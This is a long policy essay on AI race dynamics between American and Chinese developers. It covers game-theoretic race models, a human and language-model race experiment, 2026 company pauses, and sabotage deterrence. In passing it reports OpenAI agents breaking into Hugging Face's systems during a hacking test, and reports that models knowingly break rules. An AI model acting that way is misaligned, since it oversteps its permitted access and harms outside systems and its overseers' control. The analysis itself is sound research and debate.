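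For a leader's threat to restart the race to deter cheating, restarting must also be worth the danger. In Gan's model, when a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat is empty. After about six months of safety research during the pause, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible. The danger that gives both countries a reason to pause can therefore also make it harder to punish one that cheats.

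### When waiting brings understanding

In the simulations behind Gan's table, the follower races whatever the leader does. *Safety Not Guaranteed* lets both states choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a chance of moving up a level in each period. At the top level, the technology is safe. At the middle level, a state can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. At the bottom level, it can deploy only a version it barely understands.

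A hostile follower can become less dangerous when it catches up. At the bottom level, its only chance of winning soon is to take the full risk, but at the middle level it can get the same performance more safely.

The leader's choice depends partly on how it expects its rival to behave after catching up. A leader that expects both states to be cautious once they are level loses less if the rival catches up, so it may hold off on deploying. It has more reason to deploy something first if it expects the rival to deploy the most powerful version available. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which makes the conclusion more credible than either model would alone.

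Better safety technology doesn't always help. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower waits and the leader deploys only the weaker version. Above 20%, both wait. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions at once instead of waiting. The paper finds this reversal under a wide range of assumptions, but it considers only the safest stable outcome, so real states could do worse.

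The leader might also persuade the follower to wait by offering a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

### From firms to states

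*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about firms that maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some differences between firms and states favour restraint. In a disaster, the firms would lose only their future profits, while a government would also lose citizens and perhaps the country. If it takes those losses seriously, it should be willing to slow down at a lower hazard than a firm would.

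Rivalry between states may also be more intense, since military power depends on being stronger than someone else. In the September model, more intense rivalry puts β closer to α. With α at 2 and g at 1/2, raising β from 1 to 1.8 lowers the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the upper cutoff at 1. Pacing together becomes worthwhile at a much lower hazard, because each state gains little when both advance. But each still races if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on expectations over a wider range of hazards.

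A country is also harder to treat as a single player. The American companies would first have to agree on a common pace, and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not set one. A later government might abandon a slowdown that an earlier one began, which gives the follower less reason to trust the slowdown.

States can hide more of their AI development than companies that need customers can. A company usually has to release an AI model to earn money from it, and rivals can then test it. A military project might never release anything, so the delay before a rival found out could be much longer than the limits in these race models. States can also threaten sabotage, which no firm in these race models can do.

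An American government would find it hardest to judge what China would do after catching up. China's current speed is poor evidence of this, because a follower has reason to race while it is behind, whether or not it intends to slow down later. China would give better evidence by accepting limits on its most capable models and letting outsiders verify that it kept to them.

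## What have people and developers done when a rival came close?

In an experiment that simulated an AI race, players who fell behind tended to take more risks, but players in the lead were more careful only in some situations. Real developers' responses have also been mixed. OpenAI promised to bring forward some releases after a Chinese rival came close in January 2025. In 2026, with Chinese models roughly six months behind, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for weeks. When Amodei explained how much the delay had hurt Anthropic, he compared the company with its American rivals. He mentioned authoritarian states as a reason not to stop altogether.

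### A race between paid volunteers

For Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the question was what makes people choose speed over safety. They recruited players online, put them in pairs and asked each to act as a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The rules were:

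1. In each round, both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5.
2. Each round also pays a few points. Two safe players get 1 each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average is nine rounds.
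4. Whoever is further ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
5. The winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players face the same risk, but a losing player does not.

Whether a player should play safe depends heavily on the maximum risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe expects 59 points. A player who always plays unsafe wins 121.6 points if there is no setback, so their expected score is 109 points when the maximum risk is 10% but only 12 when it is 90%.

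People responded to the maximum risk much less than the payoffs would suggest. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had wrongly predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected players who accepted riskier bets before the race to behave differently in it, but found no such link.

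The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

### What the players in the lead did

The effect of being ahead depended on what happened in the previous round. The table shows how each extra step of lead changed the odds of an unsafe move, using the fullest version of the analysis. A number below 1 means players further ahead were more careful.

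| Previous round | Odds of an unsafe move multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | 0.74 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 0.92 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 1.19 |
| Both players unsafe | 1.23 |

Suppose a player who is level with their rival has a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a round in which both played safe. That chance would be 57% if the player were one step behind and 43% if they were one step ahead. The effect is moderate, since a player needs two rounds of unsafe play against a safe rival to gain one step.

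Careful leaders became more likely to take risks as their advantage shrank, which fits the lead argument. But players who had just taken a risk were, if anything, slightly more likely to take another when they were further ahead. A simpler analysis that ignores this difference finds no clear sign that leaders were more careful overall.

One reason is that players get ahead by playing unsafe, so the players in the lead included many who took risks whatever their position. Winners had played unsafe more often than losers. The experiment didn't assign positions at random, so it can't separate the effect of leading from the habits that produced the lead.

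The result for careful players is also fragile. It is barely statistically significant, and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The estimate combines players who were ahead with players who were behind, so those behind could account for much of it. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

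The rules of the game could explain part of the difference between leaders and followers, even if players had no fear of falling behind. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so each unsafe round adds 1.4 points without any risk. A player who is sure to win a nine-round race gains the same 1.4 points, but when the maximum risk is 90%, each unsafe round adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points. A real follower doesn't have the losing player's protection, because its AI could cause a disaster whether or not it wins.

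One player's setback in the game also never hurts the other, so the experiment can't test whether a shared danger would restrain a leader, which is central to the race models. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that a close follower makes a leader reckless.

### The same game played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was closest, at 54%. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, and ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

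The players made decisions in very different ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its choices changed far more with risk than people's did. Each model also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play, and people used all of them, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games.

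To study position, the researchers ran races with three to five players and gave some models a sentence about their company's attitude to risk. These are the results for GPT-5-nano:

| Attitude to risk in the prompt | Unsafe moves when leading | Unsafe moves when last |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% |

When given no attitude toward risk, the model took fewer risks when it led, which is consistent with the lead argument. When given a moderate or risk-seeking attitude, it took more risks when it led. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, which is that models that often play unsafe are more likely to be in the lead. Position made almost no difference to how GPT-5.4-nano played. When given no attitude, it played unsafe 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

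The wording of the prompt affected play far more than position did. Changing the prompted attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Language models may also be unable to follow the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models may do better, but their choices are still weak evidence about how companies or governments run by people would behave.

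### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025, OpenAI gave the clearest statement by a leading developer that a Chinese follower had made it hurry. DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X, welcomed the new competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases."

What OpenAI changed is less clear. It released the reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said in December, before R1 came out, that the model would arrive around then. A company can also release a finished model earlier without training the next one faster or testing it less.

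There is evidence that OpenAI tested less that spring. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. But the newspaper linked this to competition with Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, though the article does not establish this.

Kimi K3 caused a similar shock in July 2026 by approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost. The public argument that followed was mostly over whether to restrict open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict them. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese labs that it accused of stealing American research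 through distillation.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It said it had never advocated a ban, but it asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would slow the follower down. Anthropic argued that the most dangerous Chinese model might be trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. If so, public releases such as Kimi K3 don't fully show how close the most worrying follower is.

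In the weeks around Kimi K3's release, while some people called for slowing China down, employees of the American companies called for slowing everyone down, though not necessarily in response to the release. The statement they published on 28 July described the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

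Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Under a simple version of the lead argument, it should not have paused with a rival so close. But Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking, the ability that worried OpenAI most that summer, so the company may not have seen it as a close rival in that area. OpenAI had also had a serious problem of its own in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

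In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. Separately, early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing work on the model because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level.

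On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both developments as signs of growing risk. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* says OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and used the time to tighten and test its training environments. The article also says OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, with no restart announced, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources to safety.

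An incident and a warning sign prompted these pauses. OpenAI did not say that its lead made them possible, and a company that has just lost control of its agents might well stop even if it were behind. OpenAI did not stop all its work during the two-week pause, and even a full stop would have used up less than a tenth of a six-month lead over China.

It is harder to judge whether competition shortened the slowdown. By 11 September, five weeks after the first report, OpenAI had launched Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The public timetable doesn't show whether OpenAI had finished the safeguards it wanted by then or was unwilling to wait any longer.

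Altman did seem reluctant to go much further alone. The same article reports that, at a staff meeting, he raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories. In Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he acknowledges that putting more emphasis on safety will have drawbacks, but thinks they are worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly.

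Competition may also have caused some of OpenAI's delays, including a cancelled release, if Parrack is right that rushing leads to setbacks. A follower that makes a leader hurry could therefore slow it down, but a delay caused by a failed training run doesn't improve safety.

### Anthropic's delays, then and now

Anthropic's longest known delay came before it had any product on the market. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. Amodei believes the company arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success.

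Anthropic's delay is the best example of a developer using a head start for caution. It had a working model and no popular chatbot to compete with. But the head start was much smaller than it might have looked, because OpenAI was about to release its own chatbot. Anthropic also delayed only the release of a finished model, so it could keep doing research in the meantime. The account comes from Amodei, who has an interest in presenting his company as careful.

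Four years later, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that there was no credible concern about one. The delay therefore differed from OpenAI's pauses, although the summer's events at OpenAI probably influenced Anthropic's thinking about security.

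Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). More than 100 employees were moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of the roughly three months that a model has typically stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Lifland estimates that the actual sacrifice was much smaller, because delaying one pretraining run sets back dangerous capabilities by just a few days.

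Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways of holding China back. So Amodei thinks the national lead gives American companies some room to be cautious, but that the small gaps between those companies make caution difficult.

Amodei's proposals on waiting periods fit this pattern. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's own trial wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. He is therefore willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if his American competitors must wait too, even though the law would not bind Chinese developers.

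That is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that domestic competition limits it more than foreign competition does. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, and a company might reasonably start small. The longer wait is also only a proposal, which places no burden on Anthropic until it becomes law.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. But investors don't seem to have punished the November announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh. The shares had fallen the week before, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost, but the rise suggests that fear of the stock market need not rule out a short one.

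### Safety policies that mention competitors

The large companies have written policies about when they will hold back a dangerous model. Some of these policies make caution depend partly on competitors.

Anthropic changed its policy in early 2026. The new policy commits it to delaying dangerous models "unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026). This is nearly the lead argument written as a company rule, because the commitment to delay no longer applies if a follower comes close enough.

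The quoted words don't distinguish between a Chinese follower and an American one, but American companies are closer to Anthropic, so they would be the first to release it from the commitment. The effect on real decisions is uncertain, because Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though Amodei thought Anthropic and its American rivals were only a few months apart. Either he thought a lead of that size was significant, or Anthropic chose to do more than its policy required.

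OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used a different condition, based on other developers' safeguards. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind says in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

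These conditions depend on how careful a rival is, whereas Anthropic's depends on how close it is. OpenAI's clause could apply to a careless follower that is many months behind, if its model is dangerous enough, but might not apply to a careful one that has caught up. Few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, so how careful a rival is could matter as much as the size of the lead. However, the clauses only permit companies to relax their safeguards, and companies may never do so.

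### What Washington did

American officials have treated Chinese progress as a reason to compete harder. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry in January 2025. After Kimi K3's release, his administration mainly considered restricting Chinese laboratories and open-weight models.

But the same administration has restrained an American leader. In June 2026, a month before Kimi K3 came out, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. A senior official attributed the controls to the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities in Claude Fable 5 (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In September, the White House Accord recommended that companies give outside evaluators more access, similar to what Anthropic had already agreed to provide.

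Neither measure stopped anyone from training a more capable model. The export controls affected who could use Anthropic's models, and the accord is voluntary. They do show that the government is willing to put some burden on an American company even with a Chinese rival close behind. A pause would be a much bigger burden, and the government has economic as well as military reasons to avoid one. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A long slowdown could hurt the whole economy regardless of competition with China.

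### American rivals and Chinese ones

Martin, who used to work on national security at the US Treasury, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He wrote this in September 2026, just after Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. None of the four had a way to hold the others to it.

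Money adds to the pressure not to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, so this pressure was not always decisive. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Willison (2026), describes a more constant problem. He says companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up some of that time.

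Chinese developers can add to this commercial pressure. A cheap open-weight model that nearly matches the frontier gives customers an alternative, which could shorten how long an American company can charge high prices. If so, a foreign follower could make a leader hurry even if the leader's government didn't care about the race between countries. Kimi K3 might have this effect, but the companies haven't published the sales figures that would show it.

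Executives make different arguments about China when they discuss longer delays. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause include the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They treat countries' interest in capable AI for their security as a separate matter.

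The most plausible reading is that American rivals limit how long a company will delay on its own, and Chinese rivals limit how long American companies would delay together. Nobody has tested the second limit. The delays of 2026 were short and partial, and each involved only one company, so they were far from using up the American lead over China.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without a close follower. If Chinese models had been two years behind, OpenAI might have paused for two months in August, or it might still have paused for two weeks because that was how long the repairs took.

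Simply comparing dates also can't isolate the effect of a follower coming closer, because other things changed at the same time. Kimi K3 appeared in the same month as the Hugging Face incident, and both came during a period of very fast progress. Faster progress makes models more dangerous, which is a reason to slow down, but it also makes each month of lead more valuable, which is a reason not to.

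Companies' own explanations are only weak evidence of why they acted. A developer that wants stricter chip controls or looser regulation has a reason to emphasise competition from China. A developer that delays a model because it isn't ready has a reason to say the delay was for safety. Companies are also more likely to announce a delay than a cut to their testing, so the public record probably makes them look more cautious than they are.

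Better evidence would come from the dates when companies finished training each model, began testing it, first used it in their own research and released it. Researchers could then check whether companies tested for less time when the nearest American or Chinese rival was closer, after accounting for how dangerous each model was. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's could collect those dates without revealing how the models work.

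## Can a capable follower deter or expose reckless deployment?

A capable follower can sometimes restrain a leader, but its most discussed threat, sabotage, depends more on cyber and military power than on a strong AI model. Being close behind matters more if the follower wants to judge the leader's safety claims, reduce what the leader gains by winning, or give customers another model to buy. None of these offers much protection against a leader that uses an untested model only inside its own laboratory.

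### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that no great power would sit still while a rival built superintelligence. A state that controlled it alone might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives other states a reason to wreck the project first. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A worried state could escalate in steps:

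1. Spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. Secretly sabotage it, for example by degrading its training runs.
3. Attack its data centres openly with cyberweapons.
4. Attack the data centres physically.
5. Threaten wider military action.

The leader can back down at any step. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest trigger for sabotage is a huge fleet of AI models building the next generation without human help.

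Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. In Tan's version of the theory, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the up-front cost. If I is negligible and D is 10, the prize must be worth at least 10 when π is 0.5 and at least 90 when π is 0.1. Tan argues that a race to human-level AI has no such second strike to fear. MAIM doesn't need one, because the follower attacks before the leader finishes. The attack can even be anonymous.

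It is less clear that the threat would change the leader's mind. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that a leader loses about as much by halting its project as it would in an attack, since the project is lost either way. Suppose the project is worth 1 to the leader if it succeeds and nothing if a rival wrecks it, and sabotage works with probability q, so that carrying on is worth 1 − q on average. If the follower demands an end to the whole project, the leader carries on unless sabotage is certain to work. But if the follower demands only that humans stay in charge of AI research, and the leader keeps 60% of the project's value by agreeing, it agrees once q reaches 40%.

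A threat against one dangerous practice therefore needs much less force than a threat against all advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend these narrower threats. They add that a leader determined to carry on would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow it down anyway.

### Detection, credibility and accidental war

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a follower can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Foreign governments can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress if the next breakthrough comes from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials for roughly this reason. A follower that misreads the evidence could attack a harmless project or fail to act before the leader finishes.

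Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, fully automated AI research would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days to weeks. If he is right, a follower would have to attack on earlier and weaker evidence.

The leader must also believe the threat. Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a leader can deter the saboteur in turn. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for an AI-specific policy that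 would commit Washington to responses such as sanctions if a state stole model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over activity that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes a preventive attack less likely, but they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

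A rough calculation shows why the evidence matters. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that an American project will let the United States dominate China, and that an attack would have a 50% chance of stopping the project. The attack would then reduce the chance of domination by 15 percentage points. If it also carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, it would be worthwhile only if they considered nuclear war less than three times as bad as domination. Few governments would take that risk. If the evidence raised their estimate from 30% to 90%, the attack would be worthwhile as long as they considered nuclear war less than nine times as bad.

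The most serious objection is the risk of accidental war. Each government would be watching for a danger with no clear threshold and would fear that waiting was fatal. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, and that agreed red lines and inspections would reduce them. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy for two countries that are already racing, but it gives less reason to expect restraint from the leader. A government that fears sabotage could instead bury its data centres, hide its progress or hurry to finish. Mazarr notes that a leader that reached superintelligence before being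 attacked could then prevent the attack.

### Does a saboteur need a strong model?

Iran showed in March 2026 that a country far from the AI frontier can damage data centres. Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI calls this the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026).

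The strikes are poor evidence that such attacks deter anyone. Soliman thinks Iran tried to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans and failed (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, 2026). The sites were also within easy reach of Iranian drones, unlike most American data centres. A state could instead try to cut off the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. China could attempt that however good its models were.

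The follower's lag hardly matters for physical sabotage. It matters more for cyberattacks, because AI models are becoming useful for hacking and the leader can use its own better models for defence. A follower that relies on AI for hacking may therefore find it harder to break in as the gap grows.

A distant follower may also have more reason to attack than a close one. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A follower that expects to stay close has less to fear and can wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions deliberately balancing AI capabilities as one way to avoid preventive war, though it is mainly about how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't trample them.

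This weakens the counterweight argument as a case for close followers. If fear of sabotage restrains a leader, the leader has most to fear from a well-armed rival that is falling behind.

The leader can also threaten the follower. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports on a former American official who wants the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching human-level AI. Such a policy would protect the American lead without requiring anyone to slow down.

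### Checking the leader's safety claims

A follower that trains its own advanced models has seen training runs go wrong, which is experience that's hard to get from outside. It may therefore be able to tell whether the leader's account of how it fixed a problem is plausible. Even without access to the leader's laboratory, it could expose a danger by reproducing a failure in its own model. If that model is open-weight, as most leading Chinese models are, researchers anywhere can check the result.

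But an evaluator doesn't need to train a frontier model to find dangerous behaviour. UK AISI trains none, yet it has measured the hacking ability of American and Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, METR and UK AISI on incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI models knowingly break rules. Of the three, only OpenAI trains frontier models. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident even though the agents belonged to another organisation.

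Access to the leader's model seems to matter more than having a model of one's own, because an evaluator that can examine an unreleased model will learn more about it than a rival that can't. But a leader has reason to keep a rival state's inspectors out, since what they learn could help their own side copy the model. The AI Frontiers essay describes the same problem with espionage, where a spy who monitors a project for danger can also steal its methods.

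How far behind a follower can be and still recognize a danger depends on the danger. If the leader's current methods resemble those of six months ago, a follower six months behind should understand most of them. But some failures may appear only in more capable models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in the Chrome test, so Moonshot's engineers could not have learned from K3 how a model with that ability behaves.

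A second team of testers is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the leader's own testers miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If another team catches half of the flaws they miss, the chance that both teams miss one is 10%. If the other team uses much the same tests and catches only a tenth of them, the chance is 18%. Chinese developers who train on American models' outputs and copy American tests might miss the same flaws as American developers, which would make them less useful critics than developers with their own methods.

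People may not believe a rival's warning. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay fearmongering, and American officials could say the same of a Chinese report that an American model was unsafe. The follower's best answer would be a test that others can repeat, preferably one a neutral evaluator has already run. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

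### A smaller prize

A leading developer has less reason to deploy recklessly if winning the race won't let it dominate anyone. A close follower could therefore discourage recklessness without threatening or exposing anyone, as long as the leader expects the follower to stay close.

Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons why it might. First, AI may keep progressing without a sudden jump, as it had when they wrote in April 2025 and China was about six months behind. Second, China might steal whatever the leader builds. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even then, scientists would need years to test some discoveries, and factories would need time to make new products. RAND researchers argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding and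 recovering from AI accidents.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does the research. The table shows how, using the earlier formula for time horizons with shorter doubling times.

| Doubling time | Leader's horizon ÷ follower's with a six-month lag | Lag at which the ratio is 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 figure) | 3.2 | 6 months |
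| 2 months | 8 | 3.3 months |
| 1 month | 64 | 1.7 months |

If the doubling time fell to a month, a follower would have to cut its lag from six months to less than two to keep the gap in ability where it is now. Nobody knows whether progress will become that fast, or how much military power would come from the 64-fold difference in time horizon that a six-month lag would then produce. But a six-month lead that seems like a modest victory today could seem decisive in a year or two.

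A close follower can reduce the winner's advantage, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose, which makes the leader less willing to pause. The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues includes both effects. If the winner's advantage, W, is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 pauses alone once the cost of losing control reaches 4.3. If the lead disappears, that threshold rises to 8.9. It stays at 4.3 only if W also falls to about 0.54.

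The winner's advantage, W, must fall further when the leader starts further ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses however much harm losing control would do. If a closer follower cuts the lead to 0.1, the leader pauses regardless of that harm only when W is below about 0.19. To leave the leader as willing to pause alone as before, the follower must therefore remove more than four fifths of the winner's advantage, compared with nearly half in the earlier case with its smaller starting lead.

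It might remove that much if both countries expect AI to spread quickly and nuclear deterrence to survive. If either country still expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, a close race gives that country more to fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that worry about a rival gaining such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners.

Even without catching up, a country can also reduce what a rival would gain from better AI by protecting its nuclear weapons, cyber defences and infrastructure well enough that the rival still couldn't defeat it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI infrastructure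 more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, whoever is ahead.

Mazarr combines such defences with promises not to attack and enough investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. If this worked for China as well as for America, China could make an American victory less valuable while its own models stayed a year behind. The leading American developer would then have less to gain from winning and more room to pause, which is safer than a close race for the same small gain.

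### Customers with somewhere else to go

Buyers can more easily insist on safety tests when another developer offers a good enough model, because they can refuse an untested model from the leader and the leader loses the sale. Governments that buy AI could use the same leverage. It might be most valuable to governments outside the United States and China, which have little say over how either country tests its models.

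How much lag buyers will tolerate in a follower's model depends on the job. Many buyers who want AI to summarise documents or write short programs wouldn't notice a six-month lag. A laboratory that wants an AI to run long research projects would notice it at once, so it is more likely to accept the leader's terms.

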